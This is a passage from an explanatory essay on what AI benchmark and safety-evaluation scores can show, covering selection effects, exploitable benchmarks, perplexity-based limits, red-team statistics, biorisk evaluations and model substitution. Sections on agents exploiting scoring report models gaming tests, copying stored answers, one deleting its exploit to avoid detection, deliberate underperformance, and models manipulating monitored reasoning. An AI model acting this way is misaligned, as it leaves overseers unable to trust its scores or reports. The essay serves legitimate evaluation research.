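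Real versions of a model share many mistakes, which reduces the inflation. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the inflation would be about four points instead of six. Real versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. If their true accuracies had a standard deviation of 2 points and their luck were independent, the winner would lead the average by about seven points, of which about two would be real. *Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest kind to beat, because we can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how far to discount such a lead. But the calculation requires the average score of all the versions and an estimate of how much their true accuracies differ, and a developer that publishes only the winning score provides neither.

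Public leaderboards can allow the same kind of selection. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model on the arena before a release, and that Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The arena's operator replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases, and that the paper's simulation wrongly treated the versions as equally good.

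The operator's first point is a good answer to the problem of luck if the published score counts only votes cast after the company has chosen a version, because those votes work like fresh test items. But the company can still benefit from learning what the arena's voters like, and it can learn more about that by testing 27 versions than by testing one.

### Agents that exploit the scoring

An AI agent that can run programs and edit files may be able to interfere with the scoring. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collects several cases. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but it copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' stored histories. Without the copied answers, it would have scored about 61%. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, saw OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet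 game the scoring in more than 30% of runs. Anthropic also documented a model that deleted its exploit after using it, to avoid detection.

Wang, Li and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that directs an AI coding agent to attack benchmarks, to find out how vulnerable they are. BenchJack first works out how a benchmark produces its scores and where the scoring program handles material that the tested agent controls. It then looks for eight types of flaw and writes an exploit, which it improves over repeated trials. The exploit must go through the official scoring procedure and use only information and actions available to a model during the test. It must not solve any tasks, so a sound benchmark would give it zero.

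BenchJack attacked ten popular benchmarks for agents, covering software engineering, web browsing, desktop computing and command-line work. It found 219 flaws and a working exploit for every benchmark, and got near-perfect scores on nine. Some benchmarks ran the agent and the scoring program in the same environment, or left the answers where the agent could reach them. Others relied on results the agent could alter.

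On those nine benchmarks, even a very high threshold can't exclude every agent that lacks the skill. But the result doesn't show how often ordinary models cheat, because BenchJack was trying to break the benchmarks and had their code, while a tested model normally just gets a task. Most published scores on the nine may well have been earned without cheating, but a reader can't tell which ones from the scores alone.

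Exploits also make it riskier to search widely for the highest score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is extremely large. They call the law weak when optimising the measure too hard is useless for the goal, and strong when it harms the goal. Suppose one model in 1,000 scores 100% through an exploit and the rest score between 30% and 80% without one. A buyer who picks the top scorer from ten models will probably get a good one that doesn't use the exploit, but a buyer who picks from several thousand will almost certainly get one that does, however bad it is at the work.

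Faulty tasks can also change how models rank. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used AI auditors to look for defects in tasks, with and without records of agents' attempts. Across eight benchmarks, auditors with the records flagged on average 8.5% more tasks as having a major defect. Removing flagged tasks from five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, changed models' places on the leaderboards. The stable ranking found in the ImageNet retest therefore may not hold for agent benchmarks. Not all of these defects involve gaming, since some cause correct work to fail.

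### What gaming does to error rates

Suppose a company wants to buy an AI agent that can maintain its software. Of 1,000 agents on the market, 200 can do the job, and a benchmark identifies them with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The company announces that it will consider only agents that pass the benchmark. Now 30% of the agents that would have failed use an exploit to pass, whether or not they can do the job.

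| | Before the announcement | After the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Capable agents that pass | 180 of 200 | 186 of 200 |
| Incapable agents that pass | 80 of 800 | 296 of 800 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 93% |
| Specificity | 90% | 63% |
| Positive results that are right | 69% | 39% |
| Negative results that are right | 97% | 97% |

The original accuracy study was correct about the agents it tested, but those agents had no reason to game the benchmark. Once a purchase depends on the score, most of the agents that pass can't do the job. A negative result is as reliable as before, because the exploit lets the same share of capable and incapable agents pass when they would otherwise have failed. If incapable agents were more likely to cheat, a negative result would become slightly less reliable.

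Regulation can reverse the incentive to score high. If a high score leads to restrictions, a developer wants its model to fail, and gaming lowers the test's sensitivity instead of its specificity. The model might also underperform deliberately. A regulator therefore can't assume that error rates from a study of freely published scores will hold under a rule that penalises high scores.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

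In late 2026 the leading AI companies began to argue about a rule of this kind. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity as a measure that developers could share. It shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability. If *q*ₜ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then over *T* tokens

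$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q_t \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Better predictions give a lower loss. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that OpenAI published a figure of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and figures below 0.8 for its latest models. These must be losses, because perplexity can't go below 1. If they use natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to at least 45%.

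Pachocki argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that other methods mainly harness it. Measuring prediction might therefore help developers anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The essay gives no value for the first limit.

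Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman made the broader case for limiting how capable AI becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want companies to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

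One problem is that the loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's reply, gives Kaplan's examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A falling limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Moving the threshold can't correct this, because the loss ranks the two models in the wrong order.

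OpenAI's own figures support the objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that these figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Much of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from models that reason before they answer.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much progress would remain under a limit on loss. Ivanov used release date and loss, adjusted for differences in how models divide text into tokens, to predict the scores of 19 reasoning models on Epoch AI's general capability index. The models all had downloadable weights and were released between January 2025 and July 2026. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best models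 of this type (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on loss could at best roughly halve the rate of progress. The threshold's meaning would also change over time, since a model that just meets the limit next year would be about seven points more capable than one that just meets it today.

Kaplan also objects that loss is easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技, he argues that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is no weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never writes the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur and the logarithm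 of zero is minus infinity.

A much smaller change could be enough. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.70, within the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. Its developer makes it give a probability of one in a million to the right token in one place out of every hundred, and leaves the rest alone. Each of those tokens has a loss of 13.8, so the average becomes

$$0.99 \times 0.70 + 0.01 \times 13.8 \approx 0.83$$

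On paper, the model now predicts text worse than OpenAI's newest models, although 99% of its predictions are unchanged.

Companies can also get different figures without trying to cheat. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. He warns that comparing average loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to a shared limit than they are. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 120. If one divides the passage into 120 tokens and the other into 150, their average losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would largely solve this problem.

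Kaplan still objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of AI acting against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track the loss along with a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

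Larsen and colleagues accept much of the criticism but still support a limit. They think a numerical limit is harder to game than a company's promise to write a convincing safety case, and they expect people to notice blatant cheating and tighten the rules. Competent auditors would have to read the training data and code, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. They think that even then it might be unclear whether an unusual training method counted as gaming.

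Kaplan has the stronger case against using loss alone, but Pachocki's essay called for other measurements too. According to Larsen and colleagues, it also named the neglect of later training as one of four problems with using loss. Kaplan's additional measures could also be gamed, since a company facing a limit on overall capability would have a reason to make its models do badly on those tests. Any such limit would need outside auditors with access to the models and their training.

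### Defences and their limits

Keeping benchmark items private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but doesn't stop developers from selecting lucky results. The calculation for the best of twenty versions is the same even if all 200 questions are secret. To prevent that selection, the organisers would also have to either limit how often each company can submit a model or publish every result. Secrecy also stops outsiders from finding faulty items.

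Fresh items remove the luck that raised the winning version's score, if the organisers draw them after the developer has chosen that version. They also reduce contamination, and *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how LiveBench and LiveCodeBench keep adding new problems for this reason. But new items may differ in difficulty from the old ones, as they probably did in the ImageNet retest. Fresh items also don't stop an agent from tampering with the scoring program, because the same exploit may work on any question.

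The remedy for an exploitable benchmark is to repair it. Wang, Li and colleagues had BenchJack alternate between attacking benchmarks and fixing the flaws it found. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the share of tasks it could exploit dropped from nearly 100% to under 10%. On WebArena and OSWorld, two of the four, that share reached zero within three rounds. The figures cover only exploits that BenchJack could find, so a different attacker might still succeed.

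Checking benchmarks for faulty tasks has become cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that auditing 50 complex tasks with five AI models cost less than $15. It also reports many defects in two benchmarks that human experts had already reviewed. However, experts still had to check the findings, and the models' confidence ratings were not calibrated.

Evaluators can also read the transcripts of an agent's runs and reject any score it got through an exploit. In the software company example, if a monitor caught 80% of the agents that cheated and never accused an honest one, specificity would recover from 63% to about 85%. About 60% of the agents that passed would then be able to do the job, compared with 39% without the monitor.

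Real monitors may do worse. Wang, Li and colleagues cite research in which detecting such exploits was far from reliable even under controlled conditions, and other work in which failures often became visible only when researchers compared many runs. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reveal what it is doing. OpenAI tries not to train its models on how that reasoning looks, so that they have no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. But *An Alien Mind* reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on monitoring this reasoning, partly because its models are getting better at manipulating it.

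## Can a score show that a capability is present or absent?

A model that completes a task without cheating has shown that it can do that task. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluators may have prompted it badly, withheld a tool it needed, allowed too few attempts or picked an unsuitable task. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore argues that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

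One of their examples is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that tests whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model's tools and organises its work. With this scaffolding, the model exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. With a threshold of 50%, the first result would have been a false negative.

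Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and effort that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do, including the number of attempts they allow. If a model succeeds on 5% of independent attempts, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty. Someone who can tell when an attack has worked can keep trying, so a score based on one attempt understates what that person could do with the model. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skills, which rose to about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts. Models can also underperform deliberately, so a low score alone does not prove that a capability is absent.

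*Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) turns the lower bound into a probability model. Each test has some chance of detecting danger at its level, and evaluators take the highest level they detect as their estimate. Suppose a model is at the top of five levels, each test has an 80% chance of detecting danger at its level, and no test raises false alarms. The estimate is then right 80% of the time and too low the other 20%.

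### Ruling in and ruling out

Several leading developers have published safety frameworks that specify levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. To apply a framework, a developer has to determine whether a model has the capability in question. OpenAI, for example, places a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

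In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in its upcoming model Astra, citing internal tests and expert assessments. By September, it had concluded that the model had these capabilities. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document published with the model, describes it as the first model that OpenAI has placed at the Critical level.

Evaluators can have a model attack real software in a closed test environment, so a success there is close to direct evidence of the capability. For biological weapons, they have to use proxies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of checking whether a model helps someone pass a multiple-choice test on a relevant subject.

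With a proxy like this, the asymmetry can be reversed, so that a low score is more informative than a high one. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, describes a low score on the biology benchmarks as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but calls a high score "highly ambiguous". In the same way, a learner needs to recognise road signs before driving, but that skill alone doesn't show that they can drive.

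These two views are compatible, because Barnett and Thiergart mostly address the step from a score to the ability to do the task, and Ho and Berg address the step from the task to the harm. A low score is reassuring only if elicitation was good and the harm requires the skill being tested, while a high score is alarming only if the task includes most of what makes the harm difficult. Few tests meet both requirements, so a developer usually needs an easy test of a necessary skill to rule out a dangerous capability and a much harder, more realistic test to show that it is present.

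Who would use the model also matters. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a person's resources and expertise to a ladder with missing rungs, some of which AI can supply. A model that explains a procedure well may provide nearly everything a well-equipped laboratory lacks, but be of little use to someone with no equipment. Nobody can therefore test whether a model "has dangerous biological capabilities" until the definition specifies whom the model would be helping and what that person already has.

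### What a clean result is worth

Suppose evaluators give a model 520 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If the model gives a harmful response to each request with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a clean result in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

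The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996. For 520 trials the bound is 0.57%. A model at that rate would give about 5,700 harmful responses to a million such requests.

A model with a true harmful-response rate of 0.1% has a 59% chance of producing no harmful responses in 520. If one or more counts as a positive, the test's sensitivity to such a model is only 41%.

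Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses likelihood ratios to work out which claims a clean result can support. In a red-team evaluation, testers try to get harmful responses out of a model, and 520 is the number of prompts in AdvBench, a widely used collection. Kaur compares a riskier model, which gives harmful responses at rate *p*, with a safer one, which does so half as often. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

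$$\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n \approx e^{-np/2}$$

The smaller the ratio, the stronger the evidence that the model is the safer one. The third column of the table is based on a starting probability of 50% that the model is the riskier one. The last column is for a regulator who starts from the same probability and considers releasing the riskier model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

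| Harmful responses from the riskier model | Likelihood ratio of 0 in 520 | Probability of the riskier model after a clean result | Clean trials the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 7% | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 44% | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 49% | 92,097 |

The same clean result is strong evidence against a common behaviour but nearly worthless as evidence against a rare one. Kaur makes this point against both critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether and developers who cite clean results as evidence about rare catastrophes. If nobody can run more than 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds of the riskier model when that model's rate of the behaviour is below about one in 70,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic behaviour is that rare, since nobody has measured the rates.

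The figures depend on comparing a rate with half that rate. When the question is whether a capability is present at all, a more natural comparison is with a model that never produces the harmful response. For a rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio is then 0.59 instead of 0.77, and a 50% probability that the capability is present falls to 37%, so the evidence is still weak.

Kaur also calculates that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful response when the riskier model's rate is above 0.13%. Above about 0.27%, both results favour the safer model. At a rate of 1%, for example, the riskier model should produce about five harmful responses in 520 trials and the safer one two or three, so seeing just one favours the safer model. But if the question is whether the model can produce the response at all, one reproducible example is enough to show that it can, as Kaur accepts, however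 often the model refuses.

### Trials that are not independent

Benchmark developers often write many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, they would be equivalent to only about 150 independent prompts under the survey formula used earlier for related models. The upper bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

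Reports don't always make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model from Anthropic. The company tested 328 prompts and reported that on four of them the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate of harmful responses from the card, and that rate matters most to users because they receive individual responses.

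The bound also covers only prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench's prompts with 9,089 real requests from chatbot users and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. But most of those users weren't trying to do harm, so AdvBench may be closer to what an attacker would write than those requests are. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this.

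### Better procedures and sequential tests

Asking more questions is often an inefficient way to get better evidence. Kaur writes *q*₁ for the chance that a procedure draws a harmful response from a model with the dangerous property, and *q*₀ for the same chance with a model that lacks it. A result with no harmful response then has the likelihood ratio (1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀). This is the negative likelihood ratio of a diagnostic test with sensitivity *q*₁ and specificity 1 − *q*₀.

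A procedure can have a high attack success rate and still be poor at clearing models. Suppose, with invented rates, that a skilled team succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the likelihood ratio for dangerous versus safe is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. If fixed prompts succeeded 0.1% of the time against a dangerous model and 0.05% against a safe one, it would take about 4,400 failed attempts to provide equally strong evidence. A second team also succeeds against 90% of dangerous models, but against 85% of safe ones too, perhaps because it counts vague or useless responses as harmful. Its failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.67, so even five independent failures are weaker evidence than one failure by the first team.

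Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build models known to have a capability but almost never report *q*₁, the rate at which their procedures succeed on those models. Estimating *q*₀ is harder still, because it requires models known to be safe. Evaluators may also count too many trials. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each to the last reply, has run one trial, and a second trial requires starting again with a different expert or a fresh approach.

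Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use a statistical test to establish whether a capability is absent in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Evaluators set a threshold for the success rate and ask whether *k* successes in *n* independent attempts justify concluding that the true rate is below the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is a 1% success rate and evaluators accept a 5% risk of clearing a model that is exactly at it. They could require 299 attempts without a success, but a model with a 0.1% success rate, which ought to pass, would fail this test about a quarter of the time. If they instead allowed up to two successes in 628 attempts, that model would pass 97% of the time, but they would have to do about twice as much testing.

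A sequential test requires fewer attempts on average because evaluators can stop early. After each attempt, they divide the probability of the results so far if the success rate is 0.1% by their probability if it is 1%. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. To keep both kinds of error near 5%, the evaluators clear the model when the ratio reaches 19 and decline to clear it when the ratio falls to 1/19. A run without successes ends after 326 attempts, and one success adds about 250. A model with a true rate of 0.1% needs about 400 attempts on average, roughly a third fewer than 628. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report reductions of up to 40% when the capability is absent.

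Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also correct for testing many capabilities at once. If a model is exactly at the threshold for ten capabilities, and each test has a 5% risk of wrongly clearing it, the risk of at least one wrong clearance is about 40%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by ten, which raises the requirement from 299 clean attempts per capability to 528. When they applied their methods to published evaluations, they found that several widely cited reports of a missing capability relied on too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

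None of this corrects for poor elicitation. A thousand failed attempts with bad scaffolding put a tight upper bound on the model's success rate with that scaffolding, but not on its success rate with better scaffolding.

### Biological risk in developers' reports

Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025. As far as Ho and Berg knew, four of the companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing on whether they ran any. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

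Most public question sets were already too easy for models. The main exception was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about practical problems in laboratory work. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on it in their own specialities. Ho and Berg considered it much more informative than the others, partly because it covers know-how that textbooks leave out, but it can't test manual skill or access to a laboratory.

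The companies published too few details about the other evaluations to allow much assessment of them. In one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set its threshold for serious risk at five times a baseline score of 25%, or 125%, but the report did not specify whether scores could exceed 100%. Companies can reasonably withhold some details that could help an attacker, but the range of possible scores is unlikely to do so.

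Ho and Berg concluded that the evaluations gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They still thought Anthropic was largely right to apply its stricter ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4. Anthropic did so because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible." Its standard was to apply the safeguards unless it could rule the capability out, so it applied them when the evidence was weak in both directions.

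Other reports from 2025 drew the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, yet OpenAI judged it to be below its threshold without explaining how the results supported that. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro after open-ended testing and six multiple-choice tests. It did not publish the open-ended results, give human scores for the multiple-choice tests, or say what result would have changed its decision. Unless a test has a threshold, no result can count as positive, so readers can't tell whether these tests could have led to a different decision.

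### When every model passes

Once every new model passes a test, the test can't show that any of them lacks the capability. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is zero, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that the capability is present. Developers can then write a harder test, but models may soon pass that one too.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied a related problem, saturation. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score anyone can expect. To measure this, they compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

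$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error}} \qquad \text{saturation index} = e^{-R^2}$$

The index is near 1 when the gap is small compared with the noise. Akhtar and colleagues class an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation. Of 60 language benchmarks, 29 met that threshold, and 14 of those were above 0.9.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They replace the number of items with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and the best and fifth-best models score 92% and 88%. Treating the 1,000 items as about 32 gives an index of 0.75, which is high saturation. If all 1,000 items are counted, the four-point gap is about three standard errors and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every item, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the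 same one of five classes, although the order of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92).

Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, and older ones tended to be more saturated. Saturation was high in 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the test items private made no detectable difference. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to rule out a useful effect.

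A benchmark can stop being useful for ruling out a capability long before it saturates. On VCT, for example, Anthropic treats a score at the expert average of 0.221 as notable, and its recent models score between 0.55 and 0.6. Those scores leave plenty of room to rank better models, but they are all far above the threshold.

### What the 2026 system cards conclude

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 without its safeguards, deals with two levels of chemical and biological capability. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons.

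In tests for the CB-1 threshold, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on VCT, and 0.81 and 0.87 on two longer tasks for which Anthropic considers 0.80 notable. It did not reach the level of concern on another automated test, but Anthropic doubts that its results reflect real-world success and plans to drop it. Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has crossed the threshold. It treats Mythos 5.1 as having done so and applies the same safeguards as it would if the capability were confirmed.

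Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not meet CB-2, even though the model scored high on the automated tests. On one design task, it matched the best of 57 people from the top of the relevant American job market. Anthropic calls its automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for judging the risk, and it relied on experts who worked with the model. They found that the model rarely had new ideas, planned too optimistically and made mistakes that only a specialist would notice.

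This expert judgement is the best reference standard available, but it isn't very reliable. When three chemistry experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's and the third gave it 0. The evidence from people was also mixed. In a defensive exercise about crop disease, graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of specialists from those of general biologists who also had the model's help. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely closed the gap, but notes that the specialists kept a small advantage in spotting technical problems.

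Imperfect elicitation may also have lowered the model's score. Anthropic removed the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests before giving it to the experts, but this version still occasionally refused or underperformed, and it may have had worse weaknesses than the final model. On the design task, the model could use a million tokens, which cost about $50 at Fable 5.1's prices. The people had two to three hours, which would cost several times as much in wages. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for experienced researchers.

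It has also become harder to conclude that a capability is absent. In June 2026, Anthropic called the same finding for Claude Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's February 2026 safety policy emphasizes ruling capabilities in or out less than it did before, and emphasizes an overall assessment of risk more. That is a sensible response to tests that nearly every new model passes, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, because no particular score would contradict it.

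### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct check on the biology benchmarks so far is a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. A randomly chosen half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The researchers had picked these models for their strong scores on biology benchmarks, including VCT.

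The participants worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks, such as growing cells, that modelled parts of a more worrying process. They had no teacher and no written instructions, and had to find the right materials in a long inventory. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI users did better at growing cells, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks, which the researchers had not planned in advance, estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

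Written tests give a very different impression. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions with or without AI help. On VCT they averaged 27.7% with it and 5.1% without, so AI took them past the experts' 22.1%. CSIS describes a UK AI Security Institute study in which non-experts had to write a laboratory protocol. Odds ratios, the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it, put the results on one scale:

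| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to biology questions | about 5% | over 17% | 4.2 |
| Feasible written protocol | not given | not given | 4.7 |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.8 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The studies used different people, tasks and possibly models, so the exact figures aren't comparable, but AI seems to help less in the laboratory than on paper. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues suggest two reasons. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer. The participants may also have been poor at getting help from the models. Four in ten never uploaded an image, although people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful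 than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

The trial is itself a test with a negative result, and it was not very sensitive. Nine people completed the core tasks, far fewer than the researchers had expected. They estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. With a 5% false positive rate, a non-significant result has a likelihood ratio of 0.64/0.95, or 0.67, for a doubling and 0.27/0.95, or 0.28, for a tripling. Someone who thought a doubling and no effect were equally likely before the trial should still give the doubling a 40% chance after it. The same calculation for a tripling gives 22%.

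The models tested also date from mid-2025 and are well behind today's, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that current models could do. The tasks left out some real obstacles, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, but someone with a serious purpose could work for longer than eight weeks.

The trial only partly tests criterion validity, which is whether scores predict an outcome outside the test. All the models had high benchmark scores, so the trial can suggest that some high scores are false positives, but it provides no information about models with low scores. Participants could also switch freely between models. To find out whether a higher VCT score means more help in the laboratory, researchers would have to assign models with different scores to different groups of novices, with enough people in each group to detect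 a difference.

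## Can scores show that a model has been replaced or degraded?

Someone who uses a model over the internet usually gets back only text and can't see what produced it. The company hosting the model can save money by answering some prompts with a smaller or older one. It can also quantize the model, which means storing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) at lower precision. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model with 70 billion weights from about 140 gigabytes to 35, but the rounding changes some of its answers. The host may also run the right model on faulty software.

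A good reference standard is hard to find for dangerous skills, but a tester checking whether a model has been replaced or degraded often has an excellent one, because they can run the intended model and compare. Anyone with the right hardware can do this for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights. For a closed model, outsiders have to use the developer's service as the standard, and only the developer can check that service against a copy known to work.

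A benchmark also doesn't need construct validity to detect a replacement. Even if a benchmark named "reasoning" doesn't measure reasoning, it can be used this way if the original model and its replacement score differently on it.

### Repeating the same questions

Cai, Shi and colleagues provided an early result on what are now old models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). On MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Meta's Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% and a quantized copy scored 77.84%. Repeated runs of the same model varied with a standard deviation of about 0.15 points. The difference, in standard errors, is therefore

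$$\frac{78.17-77.84}{0.15\sqrt{2}} \approx 1.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{78.17-77.84}{0.15\sqrt{2/10}} \approx 4.9$$

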